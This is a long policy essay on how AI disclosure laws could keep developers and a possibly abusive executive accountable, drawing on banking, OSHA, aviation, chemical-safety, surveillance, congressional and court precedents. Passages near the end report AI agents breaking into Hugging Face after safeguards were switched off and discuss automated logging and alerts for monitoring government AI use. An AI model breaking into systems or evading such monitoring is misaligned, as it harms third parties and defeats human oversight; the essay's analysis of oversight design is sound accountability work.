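The regulators' average order also became 46% longer, required another 5.5 years of education to understand and contained more boilerplate. Kleymenova and Tomy think the regulators were protecting their reputations. This is a reason for a disclosure rule to specify the facts and figures that a published report must contain, since officials or companies may otherwise write longer reports that contain less information.

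Publication also hurt the banks. In the 2020 draft, banks with published orders failed 74% faster than banks with secret ones, or nearly nine months earlier, even though their capital ratios had improved. Some may have been beyond saving, but the banks' warnings about depositors had some basis.

The study is good evidence that publicity can make a lax regulator stricter, but much weaker evidence about a hostile one. The bank regulators seem to have feared looking negligent, whereas an executive that is misusing AI wants its agencies to neglect the matter, and may be glad to look harsh towards a company it dislikes. Congress had also agreed to stop the president from dismissing the FDIC's chairman at will, but *Trump v. Slaughter* has since made that kind of protection precarious.

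The researchers' own difficulties apply better to AI. By 2019 they had made several unsuccessful Freedom of Information Act requests for the secret orders, which were then about 30 years old. They later collected some from 1983 and 1984 by hand at the National Archives. The lack of a law requiring publication was enough to keep the documents out of reach that long, even if nobody was hiding an abuse.

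### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

In May 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Until then each office had decided for itself, and some had issued almost no press releases. OSHA did not announce the rule publicly, so employers had no reason to aim for a penalty just below the cutoff.

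A workplace fined $39,000 is probably about as dangerous as one fined $41,000, but the second was more likely to appear in the local newspaper. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this difference to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the underlying danger. Johnson's 2017 draft describes about 150,000 inspections, of which only 1% led to penalties above the cutoff for this added publicity, and its main comparison uses inspections with penalties within $10,000 of that cutoff. Johnson then looked at what OSHA inspectors found over the next three years at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres, excluding inspections prompted by an accident or a complaint.

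After a press release, these neighbours had 73% fewer violations, a figure that is the same in the draft and the published paper. The published paper estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same effect. The draft conservatively estimated 40 or more, so the comparison with inspections seems to depend heavily on how it is calculated. Serious accidents also became rarer, which makes it less likely that employers had merely become better at pleasing inspectors.

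This is the strongest causal evidence from any of these industries, and it supports publishing what AI companies do wrong. Frontier developers are few and watch one another closely, so publicity about one could well affect the rest.

The OSHA evidence is less reassuring about an agency that can choose what to publicise. OSHA's offices followed the threshold for issuing press releases loosely, and crossing it raised the chance of a release by only 25 to 30 percentage points. In an honest agency, that discretion mostly makes the statistics messier. An abusive executive could use it to publicise its critics' violations while keeping quiet about its friends'. A law that relies on a threshold should therefore require publication of every case that crosses it.

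### Confidential reports from pilots

The best-known argument for confidentiality comes from aviation. Since 1976 pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report hazards, including their own mistakes, to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognised that pilots would be less likely to trust a system it ran, because it can punish them. It asked the space agency NASA to run the system instead.

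NASA removes anything that identifies a person or company from the reports, and the FAA does not use them to discipline anyone (NASA, 2021). A pilot who breaks a rule can also escape the penalty by reporting the violation to NASA within ten days. Among other conditions, the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. However, AOPA warns that the violation still goes on the pilot's record.

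By September 2017, NASA had received more than 1,485,000 reports, at a rate of nearly 8,000 a month. It had issued over 6,350 safety alerts, about one for every 230 reports. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The public can search a database of selected reports with identifying details removed, which makes the system a form of hybrid disclosure. Only some reports are posted, partly because funding is limited. In an older article, InvestigateWest reported that staff reviewed every report within three days but fully processed and posted only about 20%, on a budget that had been flat since 1997.

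These figures show that people in aviation trust the system enough to use it. They cannot show that it made flying safer, or how many pilots would have kept quiet if their reports had been public, because no comparable group of pilots went without the system. Reporting is also voluntary, so a rise in reports about a hazard may mean that the hazard has grown or only that more people chose to report it.

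Pilots can report mistakes to NASA, which is separate from the FAA, the agency that can punish them. That separation is the useful feature for AI. But both agencies belong to the executive branch. The separation protects a pilot from an FAA inspector, and would give much less protection against a president who wanted to know which pilot had refused a flight.

Removing names would also be a poor way to hide which company a report is about. Hundreds of crews might have written the same account of a near miss at a busy airport, but an account of an unreleased model breaking into another company's systems could come from only a few developers, and anyone who followed the industry might guess which one. Removing names would better protect individual engineers at large companies, particularly when many people worked on the project they describe.

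### Worst-case scenarios in reading rooms

American facilities that handle large quantities of extremely hazardous chemicals must give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a risk management plan, which includes an analysis of how an accident could harm people outside the facility. Neighbours have an interest in reading these analyses, but a searchable national collection of them would also help a terrorist choose a target.

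The U.S. Congress's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999) struck a compromise by barring officials from releasing these analyses to the public except through controlled channels, while requiring facilities to hold public meetings, as a 1999 notice from the EPA and FBI explains. The government then opened 55 reading rooms at federal facilities across the country and its territories, according to the EPA. Visitors who show identification can read the analyses for ten facilities a month, and more for facilities near their home or workplace. They may take notes but not make copies. The ban applies to officials, so a facility can still publish its own analysis.

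The system works by slowing down anyone who wants to read about many plants. A person worried about a nearby plant needs one visit, but someone who wanted to rank 1,000 distant plants as targets would need more than eight years at ten a month.

The restrictions also burden honest readers. A journalist comparing safety across an industry faces the same monthly limit as a terrorist. The whole country has 55 rooms, so many people have to travel a long way, and they return with handwritten notes that an editor or a judge may hesitate to rely on. The law is an example of a workable design more than evidence that the design succeeds, because it applied everywhere at once and left no comparison group to show whether it prevented any attacks or how many readers gave up.

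Reading rooms suit information that is dangerous mainly in bulk. A drafter might use one for a company's long safety cases, once the company has removed the most dangerous passages. Reading rooms are a poor way to protect a training method or an unrepaired flaw in a safeguard, because a visitor could write either down in a few minutes.

The chemical version also has a serious defect if the government is the suspected abuser. Federal officials run the reading rooms, so they can see who visits and could shorten the hours or close the rooms. An AI version would need a host outside the executive branch and should keep its visitor records away from executive officials.

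### Counting the government's demands for data

The FBI can use a national security letter to demand information about a company's users, though not the content of their messages. Orders that a secret court issues under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act can cover content too. Companies that receive these demands are usually forbidden to talk about them, but the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 allows them to publish rough totals in their transparency reports.

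The U.S. Code's *Public reporting by persons subject to orders* sets the rules for this reporting, and PolicyRisk's *Public Reporting by Persons Subject to Orders* summarises the four formats a company can choose from. The last two columns of the table show what two companies would report if one had received 20 letters in the period, the other had received 498, and neither had received any other demands.

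| Width of band | Frequency | Letters and court orders | 20 letters | 498 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Twice a year | Counted separately | 0–999 | 0–999 |
| 500 | Twice a year | Counted separately | 0–499 | 0–499 |
| 250 | Twice a year | Combined | 0–249 | 250–499 |
| 100 | Once a year | Combined | 0–99 | 400–499 |

The bands let readers tell a company that receives a few demands from one that receives thousands, and notice a very large increase, but they hide most smaller changes. Under either of the first two formats, demands could rise almost 25-fold, from 20 to 498, without changing the published figure. The narrower bands would show that increase, but they don't distinguish the FBI's own letters from a court's orders. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Tells Twitter It Can’t Reveal Exactly How Many National Security* (2023) points out that, because the lowest band starts at zero,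 a company that received no letters looks the same as one that received hundreds. Totals across companies are even less precise. If ten companies each report 0–499, the total could be anything from zero to 4,990.

Even an exact count would not show whether the FBI was pursuing spies or the president's opponents. At most, it could give someone with access to the files a reason to check them.

In 2014 Twitter gave the FBI a draft report on the demands it had received in the second half of 2013. The FBI decided that the totals were classified and allowed Twitter to publish only a redacted version, according to Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Merrick Garland, et al* (2023). Twitter sued, arguing that this violated its freedom of speech. In March 2023 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered classified evidence from the Justice Department and ruled for the government in *Twitter, Inc.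 v. Garland* (2023). Judge Daniel Bress wrote that the government "may not fend off every First Amendment challenge by invoking national security", but added that courts must give due regard to its interest in keeping the country safe, Fortune (2023) reported. The EFF, a digital-rights group, called the ruling a new low in judicial deference to classification. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

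Of these cases, this one applies most directly to AI. A company wanted to tell the public what it knew about the government's conduct, and the agency responsible for that conduct stopped it. The litigation took almost a decade and concerned only totals, not names, methods or targets. No court found that the FBI was hiding an abuse, and the secrecy may have been justified. But an executive branch that was hiding one could use the same power, and the president responsible might leave office before the case ended.

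A developer that tried to publish how many agencies use its unreleased models could face the same objection. The number might reveal something about intelligence operations, and judges would probably hesitate to overrule officials who said so.

The part of the arrangement that Congress wrote into law has lasted. A company can publish its bands without asking the FBI, but it needs the government's agreement to publish anything more precise. A federal AI law could therefore list the totals that companies may publish and bar agencies from forbidding their publication. It should improve on the data law in three ways. Publication should be compulsory, because a voluntary report exposes the company that chooses to make it. "None" should have its own category. The bands should also fit the numbers involved, since a band of 0–99 would be useless for counting agencies when the answer is likely to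 be under 20. State legislatures could do less, because a state law cannot override federal classification.

The data reports do not show whether publication restrained anyone. Their bands are so wide that outsiders would struggle to detect any change in the FBI's behaviour.

### Readers who can understand and act

Publication changed behaviour most where somebody could use the facts against the people in charge. OSHA's press releases had their large effect only in areas where unions were strong. Employers there improved whether or not their own workers belonged to a union, while employers in areas with weak unions did not improve at all. Johnson explains in 2022 slides that workers can use publicity when they "have power to act on it". Customers sometimes have that power too. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, Starbucks stopped doing business with a flavouring manufacturer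 a week after a press release about it.

Depositors could act more easily than anyone else, by moving their money. According to the 2019 banking draft, uninsured deposits fell by 24.9% at banks with a published order, compared with similar banks without one. Insured deposits, whose owners had less to lose, fell by 15.0%.

The facts also have to reach these people in a form they understand. Local newspapers covered only about 10% of the bank orders, and understanding an FDIC order required more than 17 years of education on average. OSHA's effects were larger in areas with strong local newspapers. By 2014 anyone could download OSHA's inspection records from its website, as Johnson did, but few workers would have looked for them. A developer that only posts a report on its website does much less to inform people than an agency that sends a short account to the local paper.

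The readers of AI disclosures who have power over a company differ from those who have power over a government. Like the workers in strongly unionised areas, a developer's engineers would be expensive for the company to lose, so they can demand changes when they learn that a safeguard has failed. They have much less influence over an intelligence agency that already has the model. The useful readers in that case are people such as a legislator who votes on the agency's budget, or a defence lawyer who suspects that the agency used the model against a client.

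A drafter can test each item on the public list by naming someone who would understand it and could act on it without the executive's permission. "An intelligence agency has had a version of this model with fewer safeguards since March" passes, because a legislator can demand an explanation before approving more money. A score on an unfamiliar test of AI research skill probably fails, unless the report also explains what the model can do that its predecessor could not.

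## Choosing legislative committees and courts as recipients

Some facts about AI models are too dangerous to publish but should still go to someone who doesn't take orders from the president. In the United States, the main candidates are congressional committees and the federal courts. A committee can start asking questions the day a report arrives, but the president's party may control it. Federal judges serve for life and the president cannot dismiss them, but they generally have to wait until someone brings a case.

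### How committees keep secrets

The Constitution lets each house of Congress leave secret matters out of its published journal. Both houses have rules for closed sessions, including sessions on whether to publish classified material, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Secret Sessions of the House and Senate*.

The two intelligence committees have the most experience with secrets. *Congressional Oversight of National Security Activities* (Kitrosser, 2008) describes their precautions. They keep classified papers in guarded offices, and members and staff promise not to disclose what they read. When a committee shares material with other legislators, it records what it sent and to whom. A senator who breaks the rules can face censure, removal from the committee or expulsion.

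Legislators need no security clearance, so the executive cannot exclude a hostile legislator by denying one. Their staff do need clearances, and federal agencies carry out the background checks, which gives the executive some influence. The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to Congress, so a competitor could not use it to get a developer's report from a committee.

Kitrosser considers Congress reliable at keeping secrets and notes that the executive routinely leaks classified information for political reasons. Congress's record concerns intelligence, though, and developers may doubt that it would protect trade secrets as well when a rival would be eager to have them.

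### Eight leaders or a whole committee

The president must normally tell both intelligence committees in advance about covert actions, which are secret operations to influence events abroad. Since 1980, the law has let the president tell only eight legislators, known as the Gang of Eight, if "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States" require it. *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (Congressional Research Service, 2013) explains these rules.

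| | Eight leaders | Full intelligence committees |
|---|---|---|
| Members informed | The two parties' leaders in each house, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee | Every member of both committees |
| Staff | Absent from most briefings | Cleared staff can attend, though agencies sometimes object |
| Notes and advice | By custom, no notes, no lawyer and no discussion with colleagues | Members can study the material together and consult staff |
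| Power to act | None as a group; each leader can lobby the president or try to influence funding | Can vote to investigate, share the material with other legislators or begin a public release |

Neither group can veto a covert action. The eight leaders have some influence over funding, because the CIA usually pays for new operations from a reserve that Congress refills every year. But to block the refill, they would need votes from colleagues who may not know the operation exists.

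Representative Jane Harman complained in 2006 about the ban on notes, legal advice and discussion. The ban seems to be more a convention than a binding rule, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress*. When Congress created the narrow notice, its sponsors expected the eight leaders to decide when to inform the full committees. It is unclear whether the leaders have ever done so. Since 2010 the president has had to put the reasons for a narrow notice in writing. Within 180 days, the president must also either give every committee member access or explain to them all why access is still limited.

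After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration limited notice of the NSA's warrantless surveillance programme to eight congressional leaders, although the law mentions them only in connection with covert actions. Kitrosser draws two guidelines from that episode. The group that receives a secret should be large, skilled and powerful enough to understand it and act on it. It should also be small enough to limit both the risk of leaks and the executive's excuse for withholding information.

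A full committee meets both guidelines better than eight leaders do. Kitrosser argues that fear of leaks hardly justifies notifying only the leaders, because the same security rules bind the whole committee. Including staff matters at least as much as including more legislators, since a senator with many other duties is unlikely to work out alone what a safety test on an unreleased model means. Kitrosser would give staff access by default. The executive could object only in writing, and would then have to negotiate terms with the legislators. Kitrosser would also have legislators sign for what they receive, which would make it harder for them to claim later that they didn't know.

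The number of committees that receive a report also matters. AI falls within the work of the intelligence, armed services, commerce and judiciary committees, among others. From 1974 to 1981, the president had to notify between six and eight committees of covert actions, and Kitrosser thinks competition between committees can prevent complacency or capture. In the surveillance case, the Senate Intelligence Committee declined to investigate. The Senate Judiciary Committee held several hearings, but without the regular classified briefings that the intelligence committee was entitled to. *Congressional Oversight of Modern Warfare* (Hathaway, 2021) proposes remedies for this kind of split, including joint briefings, overlapping membership and clearer permission for members to share classified information with one another.

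### Releasing secrets over the president's objection

Congress can publish classified information even if the president objects. In the Senate, the procedure comes from section 8 of Senate Resolution 400, the 1976 resolution that created the intelligence committee. Point of Order's *A Closer Look at the Senate's Procedures for Releasing Classified Information* (2014) sets out the steps:

1. The committee votes that publication would serve the public interest.
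2. It consults the majority and minority leaders of the Senate and then notifies the president.
3. The president has five days to object. The objection must be personal and in writing, give reasons, and certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in disclosure.
4. If the president objects, the committee, by majority vote, or the two leaders acting together may refer the question to the full Senate. Nobody has to refer it, and there is no deadline for doing so.
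5. The Senate debates in closed session, starting on the fourth day after the referral. By the end of the ninth day it must finish and vote in public, without revealing the information. It can approve release, refuse it or send the matter back to the committee.

If everyone acts promptly, this takes about two weeks. The House has a similar rule, with the same five-day wait and a vote of the full House if the president objects.

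Congress has hardly ever used these powers. By 2014 the full Senate had apparently never voted under section 8. The House Intelligence Committee first used its rule successfully in January 2018, to release a Republican memo criticising the FBI's part in the investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) saw signs of bad faith, because the Republican majority voted at the same time against releasing the Democrats' dissenting memo. President Trump allowed the Republican memo's release within days. In February the committee voted to release the Democratic memo too, but Trump objected, and a redacted version came out later that month without a vote of the full House. Neither house appears ever to have used these powers to overrule a president.

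The threat of a vote on release may still be useful. *Point of Order* notes that leaders can broker a deal before the president receives formal notice, and that the president may object to only part of a release. Kitrosser warns against letting committees publish without these steps, because the executive might then tell them even less.

That warning applies much less to a report that comes from a company. The rules on presidential objection cover only classified information that the executive branch submitted to the committee and wants kept secret. If a developer sends its report straight to the committee, the executive has not submitted it, so on a plain reading the committee could publish it by its own vote, without the five-day wait. No committee seems to have tested this reading on an AI report. A president would surely dispute it if the report described classified work, and the disclosure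 law would need to authorise the company to send such material. Even so, the possibility of publishing without this process is a strong reason to make developers report directly to Congress rather than through an agency.

Kitrosser also suggests that secrets given to the committees should become public after five to ten years unless someone justifies keeping them secret. Legislators who ignored a warning would then know that voters might eventually find out.

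### What a single legislator can do

Under the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for what they say in either house. The executive therefore cannot prosecute a senator for reading a secret report aloud in a committee hearing, and a company cannot sue the senator over it.

The best-known example is from 1971, when Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and entered the rest into the record. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the Speech or Debate Clause protected the senator and an aide who helped with that legislative work, but not Gravel's arrangement for a private publisher to print the papers. A member who wants the clause's protection should therefore speak in a hearing or on the floor rather than give the document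 to a newspaper.

The clause does not stop the member's own house from punishing the member, and a majority from the president's party might well do so. But it means a committee majority cannot physically keep a fact secret if one determined member has the report. Companies may see that as a serious risk to their trade secrets. A drafter who distrusts the executive will probably accept the risk for facts about how the government uses AI, and keep commercially valuable details out of the committee's copy.

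### When the president's party controls the committee

A whistleblower complaint can be delayed for months before legislators read it. In May 2025, someone inside the government complained that Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, had withheld classified information for political reasons. The complaint reached the eight congressional leaders in February 2026, about nine months later. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the law allows 21 days (Klepper, 2026, *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took*).

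The Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint* reported that the leaders got a heavily redacted copy, which they had to read and hand back. When they requested the intelligence report behind the complaint, Gabbard's office said it could not provide an unredacted copy because of executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep some communications from Congress. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called this use of the privilege unprecedented and demanded to know who had asserted it. They added that the whistleblower still had not received the legally required guidance on how to contact Congress securely. *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026), from Warner's office, reproduces their letter.

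The Republican chairs of both committees dismissed the complaint. Senator Tom Cotton agreed with an earlier inspector general, who had found that one of its allegations did not appear credible. That inspector general could not assess the other allegation. Gabbard denied hiding anything, and her office said the classified details had required a long legal and security review. Even if the complaint was baseless, the office of the person it accused influenced when Congress received it, and the legislators who most wanted to pursue it could do little more than write letters.

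A duty on developers to report directly to committees would avoid the delay and the redactions, but it would not make a chair from the president's party hold a hearing. Even a sympathetic chair gains little by pressing for secrets. *Testimony of Heidi Kitrosser* (2008) points out that such work stays largely hidden from voters and that opponents can easily say it endangers the country, and concludes that legislators are generally safest politically if they go along. In a January 2002 poll, more than 90% of people wanted environmental right-to-know laws kept or strengthened after September 11, but when the question mentioned homeland security, 67% agreed with removing such information from public view.

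Sending a separate copy to the senior member of the minority party, as New York does with its yearly report, helps a little. The minority usually cannot issue subpoenas, but it can question officials, warn colleagues and rely on the protection of the Speech or Debate Clause.

### Secret systems that nobody fully understands

The law professor Ashley Deeks describes a further difficulty in her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*. National security work is a black box to the public because it is secret. An AI system used in that work is a second black box, because even the officials who use it may not understand how it reaches its results. In a Just Security article of the same title, Deeks lists the people who normally check secret decisions on the public's behalf: legislators, judges, government lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers. She expects AI to make their work harder and sees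 no single remedy.

Deeks argues in the Miller Center's *Losing public law values* that AI tools shift power from an agency's lawyers to its engineers. A lawyer who reviews a proposed strike or a list of surveillance targets can ask an analyst to explain each name. If a model produced the list, the lawyer may have to ask what data it was trained on, and a Lawfare review of Deeks's book notes that this is even harder when a private contractor trained the model. Legislators depend on those same lawyers for much of what they learn. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Deeks said in a March 2026 lecture that Congress and the courts are the two main checks but are imperfect and reactive.

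Developers' reports could help with the second black box. A developer knows how it trained a model, what its tests showed and how the government's version differs from the public one, and an agency may not know all of that. But a committee needs staff who can understand such a report, and few legislative staff have trained or tested a frontier model. A drafter could require the developer to send its own experts to brief the committee, and could fund technical staff who serve the committee's members from both parties.

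### Subpoenas that the executive has to enforce

If a committee wants more than the report contains, it can issue a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or testify. If someone refuses, the committee's chamber can vote to hold that person in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department for prosecution. The department, which works for the president, takes the position that it will not prosecute officials who have claimed executive privilege, according to *Modernizing Congressional Oversight Powers*, testimony from the watchdog group POGO. Congress has its own power to punish contempt but has let it fall into disuse. Anne Tindall of the advocacy group Protect Democracy told Congress that officials used to negotiate in good faith because refusal had real consequences, and that this is largely no longer true.

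Even a successful prosecution depends on the executive to defend the conviction on appeal. In September 2023 a jury convicted Peter Navarro, a former adviser to President Trump, of contempt of Congress for defying a subpoena. Just Security reported that the government obtained extra time during the appeal to reconsider its position.

Threats of contempt sometimes persuade agencies to share documents. The Congressional Research Service's *Accommodation and Contempt of Congress* (2023) describes two House committees that obtained key documents from reluctant agencies early in 2023 by negotiating conditions for reading them and threatening agency leaders with contempt. Republicans controlled the House and a Democrat was president, so the committees had strong reason to persist. An executive hiding a serious abuse would have much more to lose from disclosure than those agencies did.

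Committees have a better chance of getting information from companies than from government officials. A 1978 law lets the Senate ask a federal court to enforce its subpoenas against private parties without help from the Justice Department, but the law does not cover officials acting in their official capacity. Developers also have to worry about their reputations and future legislation. This is another reason to put the duty to report on the developer, even when the report concerns the government's own use of a model.

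### What changes in January 2027

*After Good Faith* (Curlee, 2026) recounts that Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026. They take control in January, and members of the opposition will then chair every committee. The chairs can hold the hearings and issue the subpoenas that Warner and Himes could only ask for in February. Democrats will also have the majorities needed, in committee and on the floor, to publish classified information over the president's objection if enough of their members agree.

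No federal law yet requires developers to send Congress the reports described here, so the new chairs will have to ask for them. They could start with existing documents, such as the risk summaries that developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services. A committee could subpoena the developers' copies. The summaries are exempt from California's public-records law, but that exemption does not protect a company from a congressional subpoena.

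The president will still control the Justice Department and the classification system, and can veto a new disclosure law. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. Congress's best opportunity may be to put the disclosure requirement in one of the defence and intelligence bills it has to pass every year, because a president who vetoed the bill would also lose much else in it. Forethought recommended this approach even before the election.

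An opposition majority may be tempted to publish only the passages that embarrass the president. The Republican majority was similarly selective at first with the two memos in 2018. An opposition majority's control may also last only two years. A rule that works only when the president's opponents run Congress would fail when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, which is also when an abusive president would face the fewest other obstacles.

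### How judges handle secret evidence

Judges can read secret evidence without showing it to the other side or the public. The appeals court in Twitter's case about data demands did this with the Justice Department's classified evidence. Federal judges need no security clearance, and they can seal documents that contain trade secrets. But in a closed review, the judge hears only one side's account of the secret, with nobody there to challenge it.

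The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves secret surveillance in national security cases. The Chief Justice chooses its eleven judges from existing federal judges, and they usually hear only from the government. To partly remedy this, the court has kept a list since 2015 of at least five outside experts in fields such as privacy law and communications technology. It must appoint one when an application raises a new or significant question of law, unless it finds that inappropriate. The expert sees the secret material and can argue against the government. But the executive grants the clearances these experts need, so an abusive president could try to exclude the most effective ones. A law for AI reports could let the court decide who may see the files.

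A federal judge also could not open an investigation after receiving a developer's report, because the Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes between parties with something at stake. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and rights groups who had sued could not show that the government was listening to them. Someone whom an agency secretly investigates with AI would have the same trouble. Published facts can help, because a defence lawyer who knows that an agency uses a certain model can ask whether it was used in a client's case.

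A law could give a court something to decide by requiring an agency to get a judge's approval, as with a warrant, before it uses a less-safeguarded version of a model on people in the United States. The developer would file its report under seal in the same proceeding, and an outside advocate would argue against the agency's request. The judge could then refuse permission, while a court that only stored the report could do much less.

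The executive can also use the state secrets privilege to try to keep evidence out of a case. Under *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the head of a department can formally claim that evidence would expose military secrets. If the court accepts the claim, it excludes the evidence however badly the other side needs it, and some cases end as a result. The government can make this claim even when the evidence belongs to a company. In *Reynolds*, the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash sought the accident report, and the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it even though no judge had read it. The families obtained the declassified report decades later. It described poor maintenance, and they argued that it had contained no real secrets. A disclosure law could at least require judges to read the disputed material before they accept a claim of privilege.

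### A court blocks a retaliatory demand

Courts have done better at stopping officials who use an investigation to punish a critic. Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, had reported that companies' advertisements on the social network X appeared next to antisemitic posts. On May 20, 2025, the FTC sent it a demand for documents. According to the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court that later considered the case, the demand covered the group's budgets, its studies of digital advertising, the data and code needed to repeat those studies, and all communications with anyone about requests to label content as hate speech or misinformation.

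Media Matters sued the FTC on June 23, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse (*Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*). In August a federal judge temporarily blocked the demand and found that the FTC had probably acted with "retaliatory animus", according to Media Matters. In October 2025 the appeals court refused to lift the block while the FTC appealed.

The appeal never produced a clear precedent for other targets. On April 16, 2026, the FTC withdrew the demand, saying that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter, and asked the court to dismiss its appeal. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reports that Media Matters at first planned to oppose the dismissal and accused the FTC of trying to avoid losing. The FTC also dropped similar demands to two other groups that track misinformation, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad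 Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026). One of them, NewsGuard, was still in court in October, when appeal judges questioned its lawyer about how the FTC had harmed it (Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*). An agency that seems likely to lose can therefore withdraw its demand and leave the target to prove that a dispute still exists.

A separate Supreme Court decision may make early challenges easier. In *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win*, Dreid (2026) reports that Media Matters argued the decision, which favoured an anti-abortion pregnancy centre, confirmed that judges can block a demand before the agency tries to enforce it.

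The case is only partly encouraging for an AI company. The court acted within about three months of the demand, and against an agency whose commissioners the president can now dismiss. But the court had unusually good evidence of motive. The ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* says the FTC's chairman and others had made numerous public statements that showed the investigation was partisan. A company would have much less evidence to show a judge if officials kept quiet about their motives. The FTC's demands to Anthropic and OpenAI also look more like ordinary consumer protection, so a challenge to them would be harder to win.

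Losing one case doesn't stop officials from trying again. According to Techdirt, a fierce critic of the FTC, the agency sued a transgender health nonprofit in June 2026, a month after a court found that the agency's investigation of the group violated the First Amendment. Still, judges keep ruling against the administration in such disputes. In December, Reason's *ABC's victory is the latest in a long line of judicial rebukes* (2026) reported another such ruling, in favor of the television network.

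### California's suit against OpenAI

A lawsuit can also bring out facts that no disclosure rule required. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The attack seems to fall outside the list of incidents that must be reported under SB 53, the state's disclosure law, so the suit may produce a fuller account of it than the law would.

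Each side in a lawsuit can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other. California could seek the agents' logs, the company's reasons for switching off safeguards, and any warnings from staff. Most of what the parties exchange stays private at first, and a judge can order them to keep trade secrets confidential. But courts generally presume that evidence the parties use in their arguments is public, so a company needs a specific reason to seal it. A trial would make more of the evidence public, while an early settlement might leave nearly all of it unpublished.

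The suit concerns a company's conduct, so it may show little about the government's. It could show more if OpenAI defended itself by describing what federal officials knew about its testing. The federal government might then intervene and claim the state secrets privilege, but it could not order the case dropped, because the state's attorney general does not answer to the president.

### Logs, automatic alerts and auditors

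Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) says that companies often cannot see what agencies do with their models, because government contracts often forbid them to keep any of the data. A developer's report would then reveal little about an agency's actual use. Forethought therefore proposes that the government keep comprehensive logs of its own AI use and that the law treat them as federal records, which agencies may not destroy at will. Software would automatically flag suspicious behaviour by AI systems to an oversight body, ideally something like the surveillance court or a congressional committee.

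These alerts are meant to replace a check that AI could remove, namely people's ability to refuse orders. Forethought notes that several South Korean commanders refused orders during the country's 2024 constitutional crisis, which AI systems that simply obey would not do. But AI systems leave written records that other AI systems can search, which helps auditors.

If the agency runs the logging, an official can switch it off or change what counts as suspicious. A safer design would immediately copy each entry to a server that the legislature or a court controls, so that a gap in the log would itself be a warning. The recipient would also have to deal with false alarms. If an agency ran a million AI tasks a day and the software wrongly flagged one in a thousand, there would be 1,000 false alarms a day. No committee staff could read them all, which is one reason Forethought wants legislators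 and judges to use more AI themselves. Because an alert alone is not a legal case, a court would also need legal authority to act on it.

Forethought also wants the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to have more capacity to examine AI in national security. The GAO is a promising recipient because the president cannot remove its head alone. The president appoints the head, usually from a list that congressional leaders recommend, for a 15-year term. But current law prevents the GAO from using subpoenas or lawsuits to get records about activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. A drafter who wanted the GAO to audit an intelligence agency's use of AI would have to change that law as well as fund more auditors.

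### Whom employees may tell

If a company files a false report, or an agency switches off its logs, employees are the most likely to notice. Whether they speak up depends partly on whom they can tell with legal protection.

California's *SB 53* forbids frontier developers to punish covered employees for giving information to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, one of their managers, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Covered employees are only those whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovered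 a secret government project by chance might not qualify.

For someone worried about the president, California's Attorney General is the most useful recipient on SB 53's list, because many federal authorities take orders from the White House. The term "federal authority" may also cover a congressional committee, but SB 53 does not say so, and an employee who reported to one would risk being unprotected. An older California law protects people who report violations of law to a public body that is holding an inquiry, which may help if a legislative committee is already investigating. SB 53's list does not include the press, so the sources who told Axios in November 2026 about unreleased models could not have relied on it for protection.

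The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, is broader. It would protect employees and contractors who report to any member or committee of Congress, regulators, law enforcement or people inside the company. Its list of recipients does not include the press either. The bill covers AI-related violations of federal law and failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security. An engineer could therefore tell an opposition senator about unlawful surveillance, which would be outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. But a worker who suffered retaliation would first have to complain to the Labor Department, which is part of the executive branch, and could go to court only if the department took too long.

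Government employees may also need help from the official they are accusing to contact Congress securely. In the Gabbard case, the whistleblower depended on the accused official's office for instructions on how to do so. Forethought wants to reform the rules for national security whistleblowers, above all so that they can talk to Congress.

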